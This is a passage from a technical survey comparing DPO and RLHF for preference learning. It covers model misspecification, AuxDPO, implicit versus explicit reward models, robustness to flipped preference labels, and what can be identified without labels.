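When most labels compare B with C, DPO gets a higher expected reward than RLHF, but only by moving further from the reference policy than the penalty justifies. A policy without the one-parameter restriction would reach an expected reward of 1.58, so the restriction also limits RLHF. RLHF still finds the best policy the restriction allows, whereas DPO's result depends on which pairs the labellers compared.

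The example does not depend on noisy labels or poor optimisation. The reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability, a condition that earlier theoretical work treated as important for DPO. However, the comparison assumes that the reward model can represent the scores 1, 2 and 0, and that there are enough labels involving B to learn them. If labellers had never compared B with anything, a reward model would have no basis for scoring it.

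DPO can also give disappointing results when the reference policy makes the worse of two responses much more probable, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. If the reference policy makes the worse response ten times as probable as the better one and their rewards differ by one point, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy still makes the worse response 3.7 times as probable. Yang and colleagues treat this as a break in the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, but they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also makes the worse response more probable, so the problem lies in the objective that both methods share.

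### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues based their fix on a difference in what the two methods need to represent. DPO tries to match every difference between rewards, including differences that the policy has no way to act on. In RLHF, those differences have no effect. Near the reference policy, adding an amount $\delta(x,y)$ to each reward leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

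In the example, this allows any change that raises A and B by the same amount, because the policy can only trade one against the other. The true rewards therefore split into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (1.5,\;1.5,\;0)$$

The policy can represent the part with −0.5 and 0.5, and the rest doesn't affect where the policy should move. AuxDPO adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and requires these numbers to satisfy the condition above. They account for the 1.5 points, so labels comparing A with C no longer push $\theta$ up. AuxDPO sets $\theta$ to −0.5 whichever pair dominates the labels.

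AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction, but only about half as far as RLHF does. The condition describes the policy at its starting point and becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. With a stronger penalty, the two methods agree closely. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO gives −0.05 and RLHF gives −0.053.

For a language model and $n$ labelled pairs, the method needs $2n$ extra numbers, and a penalty in the loss enforces the condition approximately. Gopalan and colleagues tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. After training on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences between chat responses, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the gap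 between DPO (46.6%) and AuxDPO (52.0%) was smaller.

AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO in experiments that trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters. This fits the paper's explanation, since a model with fewer trainable parameters can represent fewer policies. The experiments did not include reward-model RLHF, so they show an improvement over DPO but not how much of the gap to RLHF AuxDPO closes.

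### Which of the two models is too limited

In the one-parameter example, the policy was limited and the reward model was not. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the methods when the policy, the reward model, both or neither was limited. They assumed unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

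| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

Either method can produce the better policy, as two versions of a small example show. Suppose responses A and B each have a reward of 1, response C has a reward of 0, and labellers compare every pair equally often. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

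Suppose the policy is limited as before, with weights of $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Labels that rank A above C raise $\theta$, and labels that rank B above C lower it equally. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy for any value of $\beta$, with an expected reward of 0.67. RLHF with a correct reward model can shift probability away from C by favouring either A or B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on one of them and gets an expected reward of nearly 1. The other response is equally good, but giving it almost no probability reduces the objective only slightly because the penalty is so weak.

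In the other version, the policy can represent anything, but the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. Since A and B are equally popular, the best fit gives them the same score, so C gets that score too. Changing the policy then can't increase the expected reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO doesn't use the reward model, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A and B about 50% each and almost nothing to C.

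One might expect real reward models to be the more limited of the two, since they are often smaller. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder function to learn. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the best policy has to choose each token according to everything that might follow. The value it needs for a partial response $y_{1:t}$ is

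$$q^*(y_{1:t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{q^*(y_{1:t},\,s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $s$ is the next token, and $q^*$ equals the reward once the response is complete. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A reward model has to recognise a correct answer. The policy also has to learn which opening words tend to lead the reference policy to one, which can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

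If both models are misspecified but the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's implicit rewards, DPO and RLHF give the same policy, because they fit the same set of functions to the same labels with the same loss. In the one-parameter example, a reward model limited to scores of $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0 would also learn $\theta = 1$ from labels that mostly compare A with C, and RLHF would produce the same poor policy as DPO. If the two sets of functions differ, either method can give the better policy, even when one model can represent everything the other can and more.

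In *online* DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses during training, and a person or model labels them. Shi and colleagues proved that this can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and the reward model have the same limitations, because the labels concentrate on responses that the policy actually gives. When only the policy is limited, however, in some cases online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO.

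Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and RLHF used the true reward. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited, and when both were limited. These results agree with the theory, but RLHF had the true reward itself in the case where it did better, whereas a developer would have to learn a reward model from labels, which adds further errors.

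### Learning from a limited number of labels

Even when the reward model and the policy can both represent what they need, they may need different numbers of labels to learn it. Shi and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a response has two tokens and $d$ features describe the first one, but only $k$ of those features affect the reward. The reward model can use this *sparsity* by searching for those $k$ features. The policy can't, because the best first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to write next, which can involve all $d$ features.

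With $n$ labelled pairs and a reward that depends on $k$ of $d$ features, the squared error in the reward differences is of order $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many labels for the same error, ignoring constants. There is some evidence that real preferences are sparse. Shi and colleagues cite work in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features.

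Achieving the error of $k\log d/n$ requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A faster method is only guaranteed an error of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound holds once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about a million labels in this example. At that point, DPO's lower bound is about 0.001 and the faster method's guarantee is about 0.008. The faster method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it beats DPO. Reward modelling's advantage also disappears in a simpler linear model whose features describe the whole response instead of each token.

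Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 labelled pairs, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. As the number of labels fell, the explicit reward model became the better predictor of preferences, both about which response was better overall and about which was safer.

### Why a language model can be a poor reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also rank responses, by comparing their implicit rewards. Researchers had repeatedly found that it does this less accurately than an explicit reward model, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* It is odd that the policy is less accurate, because the two models can start from the same language model and train on the same labels with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model computes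 a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the network's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model adds up the log-ratios of the tokens' probabilities.

One popular explanation for why reinforcement learning with a reward model produces better policies is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found the most support for this explanation. In principle, passing labels through a reward model can only lose information. But if a simple reward model is easy to learn, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

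Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to write good ones, even though it is also a policy. Others had suggested that it would have to learn both, and that the same gap therefore explains the difference in ranking accuracy. To give every correct response an implicit reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, the total probability of correct responses need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\delta = \beta$. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can rank perfectly while producing one about three times in a billion.

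They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. A model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy as an implicit reward model and 98.0% as an explicit one, yet the implicit reward model could not produce any correct cycles. The gap between checking and producing answers may still explain differences between trained policies, as Swamy and colleagues argue, but it does not explain the difference in ranking accuracy.

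Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$. If $h$ stands for the internal representation and only the explicit reward model's final weights change, its score for some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

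where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight. The score rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is more similar to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a response that says the same thing in different words also gets a higher score.

An implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and different tokens compete for probability at the same position. If training makes "agree" more probable at some point in a sentence, it can make "concur" less probable there. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data. An explicit reward model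 can do much better if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

A controlled experiment showed the effect clearly, using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate. That is far below chance, so they had learned to reverse the ranking for most paraphrases.

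The differences were less extreme on ordinary datasets. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
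| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better when the wording changed but the subject did not. Implicit ones did better when the training data was chat and the test was mathematics or code, so explicit reward models do not always generalise better. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal, and they expect factors other than wording also matter.

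*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether reward models can adapt to different requests. Each item has four responses in different styles, and each prompt asks for one of those styles. An explicit reward model built on Tülu 3 8B picked the better response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for a DPO policy from the same base model. When choosing among all four responses, they picked the best one 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, with 25% expected by chance. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so people's own requests might give different results.

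### Choosing a method in practice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey, concludes that the better method depends on how much the models can represent, the amount of data and the kind of misspecification. Developers can't directly check whether a network can represent an unknown reward, but they can train both an explicit reward model and a DPO policy, then compare how well they predict labels that neither has seen. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the method with the better reward tends to give the better policy. The test labels should include new wordings and any subjects on which the policy will train. Even then, Zhou and Li caution that a higher benchmark score for a reward model may not lead to a better policy.

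RLHF mostly does better in larger experiments when the reward model is good. Shi and colleagues cite two comparisons from 2024 with this result. They attribute DPO's early win over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward, so this can't be the full explanation. The theoretical comparisons assume perfect optimisation, but reinforcement learning can fall well short of the best policy.

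DPO's results also depend on when the responses were sampled. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), several groups got much stronger results by collecting new pairs from the updated policy in each round than by training on a fixed dataset. In *WildReward* (2026), researchers used reward models to rank responses from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Pairs sampled before training gave almost no improvement, so the researchers recommend generating pairs during training. This approach still uses a reward model to label new responses, and DPO replaces only the reinforcement learning step.

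## Wrong labels

*Label noise* means incorrect preference labels. Some errors are random, such as a misclick, and could affect any label. Others are systematic, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer even when it is worse.

It is not always clear which labels are wrong, because under the Bradley–Terry model some labels will favour the lower-scoring response. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise estimates of roughly 20% to 40% for common datasets, whether the labels came from people, language models or reward models. They counted every label that contradicts a trusted judge as noise, so these figures include close calls.

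Estimates of the share of wrong labels differ even for one dataset. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites 25% to 30%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39%.

### What random flips do

Suppose a random error reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$, and that without errors a label would favour $y_1$ with probability $p$. A recorded label favours $y_1$ either because it is correct and favoured $y_1$ all along, or because it is wrong and originally favoured $y_2$:

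$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If $y_1$ has a reward two points higher than $y_2$, then $p$ is 0.88. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the share recorded as preferring $y_1$ is $0.2 + 0.6\times 0.88 = 0.73$, which is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a margin of about one point. The table shows the apparent size of other margins.

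| True margin | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The better response still wins if fewer than half the labels are flipped, but its lead shrinks, and large leads shrink the most. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, flipping 20% of the labels would lower the probability of the best response from 67% to 51% with either DPO or a reward model, given unlimited labels spread equally over the pairs. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.52 would restore the original policy, but a developer would need to know the flip rate to choose that value.

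With limited data, flipped labels also make it harder to tell which response is preferred. According to the analysis in *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), reaching the same accuracy takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

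Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern. They treated the scores of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth, added errors to its labels, and used DPO to train a much smaller model to write summaries and dialogue. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the reference policy by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half the time, but with completely random labels it did worse than the reference policy.

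A stronger KL penalty did not help, which makes sense because flipped labels already keep the policy too close to the reference. Removing pairs with a small difference in reward did help when errors were concentrated in those pairs, but not when they were equally likely in all pairs. This filter used the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't have. Gao and colleagues also found that the noise rate mattered much more than the type of noise, but none of the types they tested consistently favoured one kind of answer.

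### How correct labels outvote wrong ones

When a pair's only label is wrong, training can average out the error only across similar pairs. Im and Li studied when this works for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a different loss.

Im and Li analysed training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice, instead of assuming that it reaches the lowest possible loss. In their setting, the right answer to each prompt is one of two opposites. The network's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each answer, and some of the labels are flipped at random.

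By their theorem, if the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even when many labels are wrong. The flip rate only has to stay below 50% by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. The number of labels needed rises steeply when the clusters are more spread out. When the flip rate is close to 50%, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards chance.

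They checked this on artificial data and then trained all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic datasets that each cover one behaviour. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the clusters were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. On both datasets, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B separated the clusters most and tolerated flips best, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B did worst.

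A developer could therefore measure the separation before training to judge how much noise a dataset can tolerate. But the experiments measured whether the model ranked two given answers correctly, which is easier than writing a good one. The theorem also assumes the errors are unrelated to the content. If labellers always get one kind of prompt wrong, similar pairs have the same error, and there are no correct labels among them to offset it.

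### When errors favour one kind of answer

Suppose a short answer is one point better than a long one, but labellers like length enough to add 1.5 points to the long answer. They then choose the long answer 62% of the time. Collecting a million labels instead of a hundred makes the estimate of this figure much more precise, but the labels still favour the worse answer.

Labels biased towards longer answers fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly if the reward includes a bonus for length, so a reward model learns that reward and DPO learns the matching policy. A bias towards agreeing with the user works the same way, and pseudo-labels, user signals and majority votes can have the same problem. Developers can't detect these biases from the labels alone. They need outside information, such as expert labels or comparisons between answers of equal length.

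Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, compared random errors with the worst kind of systematic error. They assumed that an adversary can inspect the whole dataset and choose the labels for a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs, while random flips affect labels at a rate of $\varepsilon$. With $n$ labelled pairs and a linear model with $d$ features, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

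$$\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out constants. The part caused by random flips disappears as $n$ grows, but the part caused by the adversary doesn't. This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the remaining error is unavoidable, although the example with long answers shows that it can be.

The formula applies when the adversary acts before the random flips. If the adversary acts afterwards, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is also multiplied by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, because correcting for the flips magnifies the effect of the adversary's labels. The correction can magnify labeller bias too. If a developer mistakes the biased labellers' 62% preference for the result of 20% random flips, the correction raises it to 70% and makes the policy worse.

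### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss for the opposite label. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, minimises

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon(y_w,y_l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

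To see why this works, write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the correct label and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss on its reverse. The dataset contains the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reverse with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}'-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}$$

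The terms with $\mathcal{L}'$ cancel, and the remaining fraction equals one. Suppose the policy ranks a pair correctly with an implicit reward margin of 2. The clean DPO loss is 0.13. If 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is −0.54 when the recorded label is right and 2.79 when it is wrong. The average, with weights of 80% and 20%, is again 0.13.

Conservative DPO, an earlier method, adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This stops the policy from becoming too confident but shrinks the margins further. When 20% of the labels are flipped, a true margin of two points appears as 0.99 under DPO and 0.56 under conservative DPO.

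DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks clearly as labelled, but rDPO's correction keeps each pair's weight from falling below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%. If each pair has one label and the policy can fit every pair separately, training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two responses in each pair without limit, even when the label is wrong. The proof that rDPO learns a good policy avoids this by limiting the size of the parameters.

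In a test on film reviews, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With the flipped labels, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO with clean labels also averaged 0.99. The researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it.

A developer rarely has that information. One exception is when software reverses each answer with a chosen probability to protect labellers' privacy, so that no one can tell for certain from the records what a person preferred. Zhou and colleagues also studied this case. Otherwise, the developer has to tune the assumed rate. On Anthropic's dataset, a rate of 10% gave the best results, far below the estimates of 25% to 39%. Those estimates may be higher because they include close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, but the labels used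 for tuning were noisy too.

### Working with an uncertain flip rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, build the flips into the predicted probability instead. If $\Delta$ is the margin between the preferred and the rejected response, their loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\log\big[\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

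The correction works with margins from either a reward model or a policy's implicit rewards. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected this loss because its expectation does not equal the clean loss. But with enough labels and the right flip rate, its minimum is still at the true margin. The loss also gives little weight to pairs that the model ranks very differently from the label, so a few badly wrong labels do less damage.

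Wang and colleagues proved that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same response if there were no errors. Suppose people prefer one response 88% of the time and no labels are flipped, but a developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. The loss can then fit at most 80% agreement, so training pushes the margin towards infinity and removes the less popular response.

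The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue and summarisation, with added flips in 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels. GPT-5 compared the trained policies' responses with those of the reference policy. Averaged over the six conditions, DPO won 71% of comparisons, rDPO 85% and the new method 86%. IPO won 82% without making any allowance for flips, so part of the gain over DPO may come from limiting overconfidence.

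Correcting for wrong labels can also hurt performance when the labels are clean. In a test of models that write reward functions for allocating health workers, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that plain DPO did best without noise and fell behind a robust method as noise increased.

Other methods try to identify the wrong labels instead of assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair. It also describes an earlier method, PerpCorrect, that looks for labels that may be wrong by comparing how well a language model predicts each response. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most corrections overlook pairs with no real preference. Reversing the label on such a pair is no better than keeping it, and the pair should not push the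 policy toward either response.

### Corrupted feedback for robots

*RoDiF*, by Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), takes another approach for robots controlled by diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise. DPO tries to satisfy every label, so a wrong one can pull it away from the right policy. RoDiF asks only that the policy satisfy a large enough share. If $v_i$ is close to 1 when the policy agrees with label $i$ and close to 0 when it doesn't, the loss is roughly

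$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - (1-\kappa)N\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest share of labels that the developer thinks could be wrong. With three labels and $\kappa = 1/3$, agreeing with two is enough. Once the policy has reached the target, the remaining labels have little influence.

The tests used five simulated manipulation tasks. The robot could succeed at each task in several ways, and the labels favoured one of those ways. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way.

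| Task | Before training | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

A version of DPO for diffusion policies did about as well when no labels were flipped, but got worse faster as more were flipped. However, in two tasks Vatsa and colleagues chose $\kappa$ using the flip rate they had set, and in the other three they used 0.45 throughout. They also paired every good recording with every bad one, so each recording appeared in many pairs and most of its labels were still right.

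Their guarantee covers any pattern of errors if at most a share $\kappa$ of the labels is wrong. But it ensures only that the right policy is among those that reach the target. With $\kappa = 0.45$, any policy that agrees with 55% of the labels reaches the target, including one that has learned a systematic error.

### Does a reward model average out noise better?

Shi and colleagues showed that an explicit reward model can need fewer labels than DPO. It might therefore average out flipped labels sooner. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels, and reinforcement learning can then exploit the resulting errors.

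In Zhou and colleagues' theory, random label flips increase the error of RLHF and DPO by the same factor. However, RLHF needs good data coverage only for the responses of the policy it is compared with, while DPO needs it for those of every policy it could learn. RLHF's advantage depends on using a cautious version that lowers its estimates where data is scarce, which standard RLHF does not do.

The film-review test is the closest to a controlled comparison, because DPO and reward-model PPO used the same data and true reward, and both reached an average reward of 0.99 with clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average fell to 0.88 for DPO and 0.78 for PPO. Correcting for the known flip rate raised these to 0.99 and 0.94. DPO therefore did better with wrong labels, but this was one easy task at one flip rate.

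Wang and colleagues' results slightly favour the opposite conclusion. The table shows win rates against the reference policy for an ordinary reward model and ordinary DPO, with no added label flips and with 40% added flips.

| Model and task | Reward model, 0% → 40% | DPO, 0% → 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 80.0% → 69.7% | 85.4% → 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 79.4% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 56.1% |
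| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% → 43.9% | 75.4% → 58.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% → 63.3% | 73.9% → 54.5% |

On average, the reward model lost 14.5 points and DPO lost 17.1. But the reward model only picked the best of 20 responses from the reference policy, with no reinforcement learning. A policy trained against it would have had more chances to exploit its errors. Neither study varied the flip rate while running both methods in full, so there is no good evidence that a reward model handles random errors better. There is little reason to expect an advantage with systematic errors, since a reward model that predicts the labels well also learns their bias.

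## What can be identified without labels

Even when random errors flip 45% of preference labels, a large enough dataset still shows which of two responses people prefer. Without any labels, even an unlimited dataset may not be enough to determine this, depending on how the data were generated.

### The argument for learning without labels

The argument has three premises:

1. Preferences leave traces in data. People publish answers they think are good, correct answers they think are bad, and complain to chatbots.
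2. A learner can read the traces, meaning that it can work out from them which responses people prefer.
3. A policy fitted to these inferred preferences serves the real ones.

Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others. A conversation in which the user complains contains a trace of the user's preferences, but two responses sampled from a language model contain no trace of how a labeller would judge them. A trace can also be ambiguous, as when a user stops replying. Even a learner that correctly infers what users prefer on average can train a policy that suits few of them.

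### A reward and its negative

Suppose a developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy and records nothing else. Preferences play no part in the sampling, so for any reward $r$ the probability of the dataset $D$ is

$$P(D\mid r) = \prod_i P(x_i)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i'\mid x_i) = P(D\mid -r)$$

The reward does not appear in the product, so replacing it with its negative, which reverses every preference, changes nothing. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two rewards is then the same after seeing the data as before:

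$$\frac{P(r\mid D)}{P(-r\mid D)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(-r)}$$

For the prompt "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", suppose "YES" is equally likely to be three points better or three points worse than "YES, water is wet." If the reference policy gives the short answer a probability of 10% and the long one 30%, it produces this pair, in this order, 3% of the time. This rate is the same whichever answer is better, so both possibilities stay at 50%, however many pairs are sampled. A single label in favour of "YES" would raise the probability that it is the better answer from 50% to 95%.

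*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) describes a general version of this result, which Seeger published in 2000. Suppose one set of parameters determines which inputs occur and another determines their labels. If the two sets are independent, including in the learner's starting beliefs, unlabelled inputs don't change what the learner believes about the labels. Someone who already believes that the reference policy tends to favour good responses has linked the two sets, and can learn about the labels from the policy's responses.

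If two worlds produce the same data but call for different actions, no algorithm can reliably choose the right action in both from that data alone. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. A procedure that sees only the data behaves the same way in both worlds, so if it picks the right action 70% of the time in one, it can do so at most 30% of the time in the other. The two success rates can't total more than 100%, so the error rate in the worse world is at least 50%.

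Unlabelled data can still help a learner that gets its judgements from another source. Mey and Loog point out that a model's overall error depends on how common each input is, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the unlabelled prompts provided this information, while the reward model provided the judgements.

### What can break the tie

To learn the preference, a developer needs either observations that are more likely under one reward than under its negative, or a reason to favour one of the two rewards from the start. There are three main candidates.

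A few labels can be enough to identify good responses when combined with an assumption about how the responses are structured. Suppose that responses form two separate groups, one good and one bad. Unlabelled responses are enough to find the groups but not to tell which is good. If each label is right 95% of the time, one comparison between the groups identifies the good one with 95% confidence, and the majority of three does so with over 99%. Pseudo-labelling extends a few labels to many responses in this way. If the groups differ in something other than quality, such as language, the pseudo-labels will track that difference instead, and Mey and Loog warn that unlabelled data can then make a model worse than one trained on the labels alone.

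Data may also reveal a preference if that preference affected how the data was produced. Suppose a person who tries to give the better answer succeeds 80% of the time. If that person wrote "YES", the probability that "YES" is better rises from 50% to 80%, even though nobody compared the answers.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) proposed a rule for such cases, which is that unlabelled inputs should help when the label causes the input, but not when the input causes the label. Its analysis of results from three earlier studies supported this. For example, an illness causes its symptoms, so unlabelled records of symptoms can help with diagnosis, while records of the illness's causes should not. When a labeller compares two finished responses, the responses cause the ranking, so unlabelled responses should not help. If someone deliberately writes a good answer and then a spoiled version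 of it, the ranking is decided before the responses are written, and it can be read from how the data was made.

The remaining candidate is a pretrained model that already represents the concept. Its training text includes people praising, correcting and complaining, so it may represent whether an answer follows an instruction. This approach also relies on data shaped by preferences, but other people produced that data earlier and for other purposes. A developer who elicits the concept still has to check that it is the right one and determine which end of it means "good".

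### Which ambiguities affect the policy

Labels distinguish a reward from its negative, but they do not determine the reward completely. Bradley–Terry labels leave an unknown constant for each prompt, which does not change the best policy. But if labellers compared responses A with B and C with D to the same prompt, and never compared across the two pairs, each pair would have its own constant. The labels would then not show whether A is better than C, and that can change the best policy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) finds that how efficiently a model can learn depends on these links between comparisons and on the size of the margins.

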